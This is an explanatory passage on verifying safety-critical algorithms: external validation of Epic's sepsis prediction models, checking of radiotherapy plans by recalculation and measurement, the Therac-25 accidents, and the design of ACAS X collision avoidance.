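Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The name refers to a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve equals the probability defined above.

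In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, over ten months in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research, reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and that the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. With so many cases, the sampling error in the 67% is less than two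 points either way, so chance cannot explain the result.

For a ward of 100 such patients, the figures come to roughly this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| No sepsis | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

An alert raises a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowers it only to about 5%. Staff would need to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. If they re-examined patients every time the score was high, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours.

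Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses. But at a higher threshold, the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would stay at 0.63 because it covers every threshold.

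An alert is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time and about 684 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 867 patients treated late, or 21%, hardly more than the 18% it flagged among all patients. This comparison may understate the model's value if its alerts led doctors to treat some patients promptly.

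### Labels that followed the doctors

Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs mainly to Epic's labels, the record of which training patients had sepsis and when. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, but billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition, so the fall in the AUC reflects both.

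The model also used antibiotics as an input, so doctors who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score and then receive an alert for a condition they already suspected. A second Michigan group, led by Fahad Kamran, tested how much this mattered by using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

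### Why a proof would have missed the fault

The formula is simple enough that engineers could have proved that the program computes the weighted sum correctly for every possible record, keeps the score between 0 and 100, and raises an alert exactly when the score reaches the threshold. An alert with all these properties could still miss two-thirds of cases. Retraining with other random seeds would not have exposed the fault either, because every version would have learned from the same labels.

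Hospitals want an alert before sepsis begins and no alert otherwise. Proving that a system does this would require a formal definition of sepsis, and there are several competing ones. Sepsis-3, the usual one in research, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. A program treats infection as suspected when a patient's record shows an order for a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics close to that time. This rule is precise enough to program, but it depends on what doctors do. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that it leaves out anyone with sepsis who never receives cultures and antibiotics. If a hospital starts ordering more cultures, its recorded sepsis rate can also rise without any change in its patients' health.

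The choice of sepsis definition also changes the measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one version of Epic's revised model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases).

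Even if everyone agreed on a definition of sepsis, two patients with identical records at noon could differ by evening, one with sepsis and the other without. Any alert computed from the noon records would give both patients the same prediction, so it would be wrong about one of them. We can therefore establish only how often the alert is right, which requires counting outcomes.

The Michigan team tested the proprietary model without knowing how it worked. They needed only its scores, the hospital's records and a definition of sepsis chosen independently of the developer. Any hospital with the model and enough past patients could have run the same test before turning on the alert. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without such a test.

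### Differences between hospitals

A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the original model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. This is distribution shift between hospitals, and it means the alert may work worst where staff need it most.

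*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. The review estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results came from real differences between the settings rather than chance. That percentage tends to be high when samples are this large, because chance contributes little variation, but it still means the average is a poor guide to the result at another hospital.

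### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and is trained on data from each health system's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using data collected after each had started using it. The original ran silently in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The revised model performed better at every site and every threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. This is strong evidence of a real gain, because the visits took place after training had finished. This time, the results also supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

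The sites still differed considerably. In the table, the threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of the sepsis cases the researchers included.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
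| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nobody would notice without local data. At all four sites, most alerts were false. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make them more accurate.

The excluded cases were patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using scores for such patients. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. That count is harsh, since there is little to predict when a patient arrives with sepsis, but hospitals should know that the alert will not cover these patients.

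A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were much less ill than a patient with sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder. Easy comparisons may also explain part of the difference between the four health systems. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and almost a day at Michigan.

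Both teams checked whether the revised model still relied on doctors having already begun to test for or treat sepsis. Wong and colleagues moved the onset of sepsis back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before such orders and concluded that performance did not fall significantly, which is too favourable a summary of their results. Under Sepsis-3, cutting off the data at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but doing so at the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy improved, though, so the cut-off probably also changed the mix of patients. For comparison, Dutta and colleagues cite a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for the original model in Kamran's study.

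At the four health systems, doctors saw the alerts, and an alert could prompt the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. That would make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates there did not change noticeably. The Massachusetts study avoided this problem because doctors did not see the alerts, so the model could not affect which patients counted as sepsis cases.

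### Whether alerts save lives

An accurate alert helps only if staff respond and the response changes the outcome. The largest study to support such a benefit, published by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, examined a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Johns Hopkins developed TREWS with nurses and intensive-care doctors. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

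After adjustment for recorded differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% in that group and 17.6% in the comparison group. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients also flagged as high risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that markets TREWS.

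Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study measured the effect of responding quickly, not of having the system. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm, and their choices may have depended on the patient's condition. Suppose half the patients have typical symptoms and a 12% risk of death, the other half have puzzling symptoms and a 20% risk, and a quick response makes no difference to either. If clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the typical cases and 30% of the puzzling ones, 14.4% of the promptly confirmed group die, compared with 17.6% of the rest. This 3.2-point gap is almost the same as the reported one. The adjustment removes this effect only to the extent that puzzling cases can be identified from the records.

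Studies that compare a hospital before and after it installs an alert can also overstate the benefit if staff start recording milder cases. Dutta and colleagues warn that this may have happened in a study where the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's original model came into use. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients died before the alert, and the hospital then also counts 25 milder cases with one death among them, mortality falls from 20% to 16.8% even though the alert has saved no one.

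Randomised trials avoid both problems, because chance decides which patients have an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two. In the first, with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. It also raised the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it cannot show how much the flag contributed. In the second, with 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes.

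These trials support the claim that alerts speed up treatment, but they were too small to settle whether alerts prevent deaths. A trial would need about 3,900 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 17.6% to 14.3%. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths, so the effect of Epic's revised model on survival is still unknown.

### Deterministic checks on the inputs

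Every score depends on data that people and machines enter, and a program can check much of that data with certainty. These checks matter most when a model moves to a new hospital. Before training the revised model in Massachusetts, the team had to match each of its inputs to the equivalent entry in the local records. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) took a score developed on US data to a Dutch hospital, and in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* they describe difficulties with the inputs, the patients and the outcome definition.

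Units are the simplest case. Some laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about nine times larger for the same sample. A healthy result of 9 milligrams per decilitre would indicate severe illness if the model treated it as 9 millimoles per litre. A filter for impossible values would miss the error because very sick patients do reach 9 millimoles per litre. A check that compares the recorded unit with the expected one catches it every time.

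The software needs rules for handling missing values. Epic advised disregarding a first-hour score without a blood count, based on its statistical finding that such scores varied too much. Engineers can prove that the software follows this rule for every patient. In Massachusetts, the software treated a blank oxygen entry as meaning that the patient was breathing ordinary air. It can apply that rule perfectly and still be wrong about a patient whose oxygen mask nobody recorded.

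Timestamps matter in testing as well as in use. If a database files a blood result under the time a nurse drew the sample, a test on old records may let the model use the result hours before any doctor could have seen it. A program can compare the time of each prediction with the time when each of its inputs became available, and reject the prediction if any input came later.

The same method can detect inputs that follow a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. For each prediction, the program checks whether anyone had already ordered a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. Testers can then report accuracy separately for predictions made before and after the first such order, and developers can remove the orders from the model's inputs. But the program checks only for the signals it has been given. A worried nurse may measure blood pressure more often without ordering anything, and a model can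 learn from the extra readings, much as the kidney model that D'Amour and colleagues studied had learned from the timing of blood tests. Testers can add this signal to the check only if they already suspect it.

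## Radiotherapy plans found by search and checked by recalculation

A radiotherapy plan is easier to check than a sepsis alert, which nobody can tell is right at the moment it sounds. The laws of physics determine the dose that given beams deposit in a given body, so a second program can calculate it before treatment starts. Most radiotherapy uses X-rays from a linear accelerator that turns around the patient. The beams pass through healthy organs to reach the tumour, so the machine fires from many directions at varying intensities, and the doses add up in the tumour while staying lower elsewhere. A computer search chooses the intensities, and the hospital then applies output checks to the plan.

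### From dose goals to a score

Planning starts from a scan on which a doctor outlines the tumour and the nearby organs. Software divides the body into small cubes, or voxels, and each beam into narrow beamlets. The dose in voxel i is then a sum over the beamlets:

d_i = Σ A_ib × x_b, taken over all beamlets b

Here x_b is the intensity of beamlet b, and A_ib is the dose, in gray (Gy), that beamlet b deposits in voxel i per unit of intensity. Calculating the dose from known intensities is the forward problem, which always has a solution. Planners face the inverse problem of finding the intensities that produce the dose they want. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) points out that the inverse problem may have no solution, because no radiation field can produce some dose patterns. For example, X-rays cannot reach a deep tumour without irradiating the tissue in front of it.

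Planning software therefore looks for a good compromise. It combines the goals into an objective function, a single number that grows as a plan departs from them. A simple objective is

F = w_T × average of (d_i − P)² over the tumour + w_O × average of [max(0, d_i − L)]² over the organ

P is the prescribed dose and L is the organ's upper limit. The first term penalises tumour dose above or below P, while the second penalises only organ dose above L. The weights w_T and w_O set the importance of each goal. Clinical objectives have more terms. For example, *Improving Observed Decisions Quality using Inverse Optimization* (2024) includes the maximum and average dose to each organ, and dose-volume limits, which restrict how much of an organ may receive more than a certain dose.

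Suppose the prescription is 50 Gy and the organ's limit is 20 Gy, and a plan gives the whole tumour 48 Gy and the whole organ 23 Gy. With both weights at 1, F is 4 + 9 = 13. Raising every intensity by 4% brings the tumour to 49.9 Gy and the organ to 23.9 Gy, and F rises to 15.4, so the search would rank this plan as worse. With a tumour weight of 5, the same change lowers F from 29 to 15.4. Only the weights represent which compromise the doctor would prefer, so planners often adjust them and run the search again.

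The accelerator shapes its beam with a multileaf collimator, a set of thin metal leaves that slide in and out. The planning system used in *Monte Carlo vs. Pencil Beam based optimization of stereotactic lung IMRT* (Sikora, Muzik and colleagues, 2009) first finds ideal beamlet intensities. It then converts them into a series of leaf openings that the machine can deliver and adjusts the shape and weight of each opening.

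### Searching with random steps

With the simple objective above, finding the beamlet intensities is a convex problem, like fitting the plain logistic regression in the heart-attack study. Choosing leaf openings is a non-convex problem, and adding dose-volume limits generally makes a problem non-convex too. In these cases, a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, even though a much better plan exists.

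Simulated annealing can escape from such a plan. The program makes a small random change, such as moving one leaf, and recalculates F. It keeps the change if F falls. If F rises by an amount Δ, the program keeps the change with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

T, which engineers call the temperature, starts high, and the program lowers it gradually. In the example with equal weights, the 4% increase in intensity raised F by 2.4. The program would accept this worse plan 62% of the time at a temperature of 5 and less than 1% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature falls, the program rejects worse plans more often and the search settles on a plan.

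Planners also use this method for brachytherapy, in which doctors place small radioactive seeds inside the body. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a 2021 system in which a neural network proposed the needle positions and simulated annealing placed the seeds. The system took 3 minutes per plan, compared with 20 by hand. According to the review, 90% of the plans were acceptable, but 60% needed minor changes and 30% needed major ones, so "acceptable" seems to have included plans that needed major changes.

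### Plans that score well only in the fast model

A search may calculate the dose thousands of times, so planning software often uses a fast approximation during the search and a slower, more accurate method for the final dose. The approximation is least reliable where narrow beams pass between tissues of different density, as they do around a small tumour in the lung.

A long search favours plans whose flaws the fast model underestimates, so these errors do not simply cancel out. Picking the best of twenty trained models similarly favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose the prescription is 50 Gy and two plans differ only in the dose they give the tumour. Plan A gives 47 Gy but the fast model calculates 50, while plan B gives 49 Gy and the model calculates it correctly. The search picks A. Recalculating the dose afterwards corrects the figure for plan A, but the patient still has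 the wrong plan. Physicists call this error in the choice of plan a convergence error.

Sikora and colleagues demonstrated it on one lung patient. They planned the treatment with a fast "pencil beam" model, then recalculated the dose with a Monte Carlo program, which simulates the paths of individual particles. They also ran a separate search that used Monte Carlo in its second stage. The table shows the results for one beam energy, 6 megavolts (MV), on a scan taken as the patient breathed out.

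| Goal | Prescription or limit | Fast-model plan, as the fast model calculated it | Same plan, recalculated by Monte Carlo | Plan found using Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tumour dose | 55 Gy | 54.3 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| Average dose to the right lung | 9 Gy | 8.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Estimated damage to the right lung | 21% | 20.5 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Excess dose to other tissue | 0.24 Gy | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

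The fast-model plan seemed to meet every organ limit, but it broke all three limits in the table. Reducing its intensities would not have fixed the plan. If both plans are scaled so that the tumour receives 55 Gy, the lung receives about 10.0 Gy from the fast-model plan and 9.4 Gy from the other. A constant correction would not work either, because the fast model underestimated the tumour dose at 6 MV and overestimated it at 15 MV. In tests with a plastic tumour inside a block of cork, Monte Carlo agreed with film measurements to within 2%, while the fast model was wrong by up to 8%.

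In a larger comparison, *Improving VMAT dose calculation accuracy and planning quality*, Guida, Ma and colleagues (2025) planned treatments for 50 lung patients with an older and a newer fast model. The goal was for at least 95% of the target to receive 50 Gy. The older model's estimate of the dose reaching 95% of the target was 2.5% too high on average, and 11.4% too high in the worst case. For one patient, whose tumour lay against the ribs, the older model's plan actually gave 95% of the target only 47.0 Gy. Strengthening all the beams by nearly 6% brought this up to 50 Gy, but raised the dose in the hottest part of the ribs from 56.4 to 59.9 Gy, above the limit of 57 Gy. With the newer model, the search found a plan that reached 50.6 Gy, so the beams only had to be weakened slightly.

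Across the 50 patients, 32% of plans fell below the hospital's quality standard with the older model and 10% with the newer one. Guida and colleagues ran the newer model in a newer version of the search software, so other changes in the software may explain part of the improvement.

Such errors are harder to see when they affect only a small part of the target. *Algorithm for correcting optimization convergence errors in Eclipse* gives the example of head and neck tumours, where the fast model is unreliable mainly near the skin. The usual dose summary covers the whole target, and the unreliable region is too small to change it much.

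### Dose limits and machine limits

After the search, a program can compare the plan with a list of dose limits. At Guida and colleagues' hospital, for instance, the hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres of the spinal cord had to receive less than 28 Gy. This check is deterministic, but it is reliable only if the calculated dose is accurate. The fast-model plan in the table would have passed it for every organ.

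Doctors also treat many of these limits as negotiable. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) reports that most accepted plans do not meet all the clinical guidelines, because the goals conflict and some limits are too strict for some patients. The program can determine whether a plan exceeds a limit, but a doctor has to decide whether the excess is justified.

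Machine limits leave less room for judgement. The leaves have a maximum speed, and very small openings are hard to model, so Sikora and colleagues ruled out any below 0.64 square centimetres. *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* notes that when the machine moves while the beam is on, someone must also verify that it can physically carry out the plan. A program can do this deterministically by checking every leaf position and speed in the plan file, but it cannot detect a worn leaf that stops short of its programmed position.

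### Independent recalculation

Hospitals have used second calculations to confirm planned doses since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) sets out guidelines for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) on checking modern plans. According to a summary by the software vendor Radformation in *What is a Medical Physicist?*, the group recommends a second calculation for every such plan, using an algorithm or beam data independent of the planning system.

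There is good evidence that planning systems need this check. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) sends hospitals a phantom, a model of a head and neck with radiation detectors inside. The hospitals scan it, plan a treatment and irradiate it as if it were a patient. Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors*, recalculated 259 of these treatments. They counted a planning system as having a considerable error if their recalculation was closer to the measured dose than the system's calculation, by 2% on average or 3% at one point. They found such errors in 45 of the 259 treatments (17%), including 13 of the 19 that failed IROC's test and 32 that passed.

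*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019) compared IROC's recalculation with the hospitals' own beam measurements on 339 phantom results. At the usual thresholds, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failing treatments. Kry's conference summary of an early version gives the sensitivities as 72% for recalculation and 6% for measurement. Recalculation also had a higher AUC, which covers every threshold (0.79 compared with 0.60), so its advantage did not come just from flagging more plans. The percentages are probably based on few failures, though. If about 7% of the treatments failed, as in the study by Kerns and colleagues, there were only about 25. Neither method was good at finding modest errors.

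IROC based its recalculation on its own reference measurements. A hospital's check may be weaker if it builds both the planning and recalculation programs from one set of measurements. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* warns that a mistake in those measurements can enter both programs. The programs can also agree on a wrong dose if both receive the wrong scan or the same misplaced outline.

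### Measuring the delivered beam

To find out what the machine really does, staff deliver the plan to a phantom, usually a uniform block containing detectors, and compare the measured doses with those calculated for the same block. Simple subtraction is misleading at the edge of a beam, where the dose changes so steeply that a harmless shift of a millimetre produces a large difference. Physicists therefore use the gamma index, which allows a small error in dose or position. With the common 3%/2 mm criterion, its value at a measured point is

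γ = smallest value of √[(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 3%)²] over nearby calculated points

The point passes if γ is at most 1. Suppose the detector reads 208 units where the plan predicts 200, and 3% of the reference dose is 6 units. At that spot γ is 8/6, or 1.33, which fails. But if the plan predicts 204 units one millimetre away, γ there is √[(1/2)² + (4/6)²] = 0.83, and the point passes.

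*Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch et al., 2018), the report of AAPM Task Group 218, recommends that at least 95% of points pass. If fewer pass, physicists should look for a cause. If fewer than 90% pass, they should not use the plan unless the failing points lie where the difference is clinically unimportant. The calculation leaves out regions that receive less than 10% of the reference dose, because large areas with almost no radiation would pass easily and raise the score.

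This check is partly statistical, because detectors and machines vary from one measurement to the next and the criterion concerns a share of points. If 500 of 10,000 points fail, the plan still reaches 95%, and in principle all 500 could lie in one important place. The result also depends on the software. The task group sent several vendors the same calculated and measured doses from one treatment. At 3%/2 mm, the benchmark method passed 97.1% of points and one vendor's program passed 94.5%, so the choice of program could determine whether a result fell below 95%.

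Measurement in a phantom also misses errors that don't affect the phantom. Miften and colleagues list mistakes in handling differences in tissue density, which a uniform block doesn't have, and in positioning the patient. *Independent calculation of dose from a helical TomoTherapy unit* adds the use of the wrong patient's scan or the wrong table for converting scan values into densities. Recalculating the dose on the patient's scan can catch some of these mistakes, but only a measurement can reveal that a machine isn't following its instructions. Both checks are therefore worth keeping, although the phantom studies found measurement much less sensitive than recalculation. Task Group 219's report cites recent studies in which measurement detected only 5% of plan errors.

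### When the more accurate check is random

A Monte Carlo program uses random numbers to decide where each simulated particle scatters, so two runs with different seeds give slightly different doses, and the program is not strictly a deterministic check. According to *Impact of dose calculation accuracy on inverse linear energy transfer optimization*, an experimentally validated Monte Carlo program is generally more accurate than faster deterministic methods. Repeating a pencil-beam calculation reproduces its error exactly, so repetition does not reveal the error.

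The random error of a Monte Carlo run is easier to manage because the program can estimate its size, and simulating four times as many particles halves it. If a plan would give the ribs 57.5 Gy, just over a limit of 57 Gy, and the calculation has a random error of 1%, about 19% of runs would put the dose below the limit and pass the plan. With four times as many particles, about 4% would. A hospital can also set its limit slightly lower to allow for the error.

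Simulating more particles in a Monte Carlo calculation does not correct errors in the patient model. In a study by Sikora and colleagues, the tumour moved 2.9 centimetres with each breath. A Monte Carlo calculation on a single scan gave an effective tumour dose of 53.3 Gy, but repeating the calculation for eight phases of breathing gave 57.4 Gy. Calculations on the single scan underestimated the tumour dose in every Monte Carlo plan the team tried, while the organ doses hardly changed. The team judged the bias predictable enough to be safe, though they had studied only one patient.

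A fast deterministic method can still be adequate where its error is known to be small. According to the same paper on energy transfer, the pencil-beam model is probably good enough for proton beams under ordinary settings, but not for plans with steeply sloping beam intensities. A recalculation is useful only if its error is known for the kind of plan being checked and it does not repeat the planning system's mistakes.

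### Machine-learned prostate plans

Machine learning can shorten the search by learning from earlier plans. In 2021, Chris McIntosh, Thomas Purdie and their colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto reported a system that did this for prostate cancer. UroToday's *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative intent radiation treatment* (2022) describes a feasibility stage in which three reviewers assessed plans for 17 patients, followed by a simulation in which seven oncologists compared machine-learned and human plans for 50 past patients. The team then used the system in the clinic, where doctors chose plans for real treatment.

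Bassett (2021), in *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?*, reports that doctors in the blinded comparison judged 89 of 100 machine-learned plans acceptable, 92% in simulation and 86% in the clinic. With about 50 patients in each phase, the six-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that the median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 to 47 hours.

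Preference changed much more. Hospital Healthcare reports that doctors chose the machine-learned plan over the human one in 83% of comparisons in simulation but 61% in the clinic (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). The overall share was 72%, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology* (2021). The researchers could not fully explain the fall, but suggested that simulations do not reproduce everything that affects a decision about a real patient. The two phases also involved different patients. These results concern doctors' judgements and do not show whether the plans cured more patients or caused fewer side effects.

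Newer systems also outline the tumour and organs. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer*, from 2025, describes software that does both the outlining and the planning with one click, and reports that its plans stayed within the variation between human investigators. That is a generous standard, because doctors still differ significantly over where the target lies. A 2026 review, *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, names accurate outlining and fitting the dose to the patient as the two key factors in successful treatment. Recalculation cannot detect a wrong outline, because it would accurately calculate the dose to the wrong tissue. Testers have to compare the software's outlines with those of experts on a sample of patients, and the experts may disagree.

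Automatic outlining may help detect errors that the gamma index misses. *Using deep learning generated CBCT contours for online dose assessment*, also from 2025, examined prostate treatments with a 4-millimetre shift, air in the rectum, or both. The average gamma pass rate was above 96% in every case, even with a stricter criterion of 2%/2 mm. In the shifted cases, most failing points were at the skin. When a patient moves slightly, the dose pattern probably stays almost the same while the organs move within it. Outlines drawn on a scan from the day of treatment let staff calculate the dose to each organ in its current position.

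### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Even when a treatment plan is sound, a patient can be harmed if the machine delivers something different. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), came to rely on software for safety. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the beam from operating in an unsafe state, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25.

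The two machines shared some software, and engineers later found related faults in the Therac-20. Those faults had injured nobody because the interlocks stopped the beam. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and did not show that a machine that kept only the software would be safe.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant hours of use. Even if all those hours had passed without a failure, the rule of three would limit the failure rate only to about one in 900 hours. Yet when two hospitals reported suspected overdoses in early 1986, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

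In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) wrote that the machine had no independent checks that it was operating correctly. She also argued that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, so showing that a program meets its requirements would not prevent them. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. If its detector and switch work, the circuit limits an overdose caused by either a programming error or a broken part.

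## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It updates its advice about once a second, and the pilot has only seconds to act on it, so engineers must do nearly all the checking before the flight. Large airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a table, which in its original form is too large for current aircraft computers. Researchers have compressed the table into small neural networks, which have become a standard test for programs that prove properties of networks.

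### A table of best advisories

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites an estimate from simulations that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. But its assumptions suited the traffic of the 1990s, and it raises many unnecessary alerts in today's denser traffic. Distribution shift can therefore affect even a system with no learned parts. This is hard to fix because changing one rule can have distant effects on both safety and the number of alerts.

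The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a calculation. They describe the state of an encounter with a few numbers. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, these are the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also recommends turns, based on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and on both aircraft's speeds. A model gives the probability of moving from one state to another, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay.

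The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If the risk of collision is 0.5% with no advisory and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 5 points with no advisory and 11 with a climb, so the system should issue no advisory. If the risks are 4% and 0.5%, the expected penalties are 40 and 15, and the system should advise a climb. A computer makes this comparison for every state, working backwards from the last moment before a collision so that each state's penalty reflects the best later decisions. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table with a score for every advisory in every state.

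The best table doesn't always do what a person would expect. When a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it, the table issues no advisory, because an advisory would only add to the cost. When the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher. The best table would therefore violate the specification "always issue an advisory when a collision is imminent."

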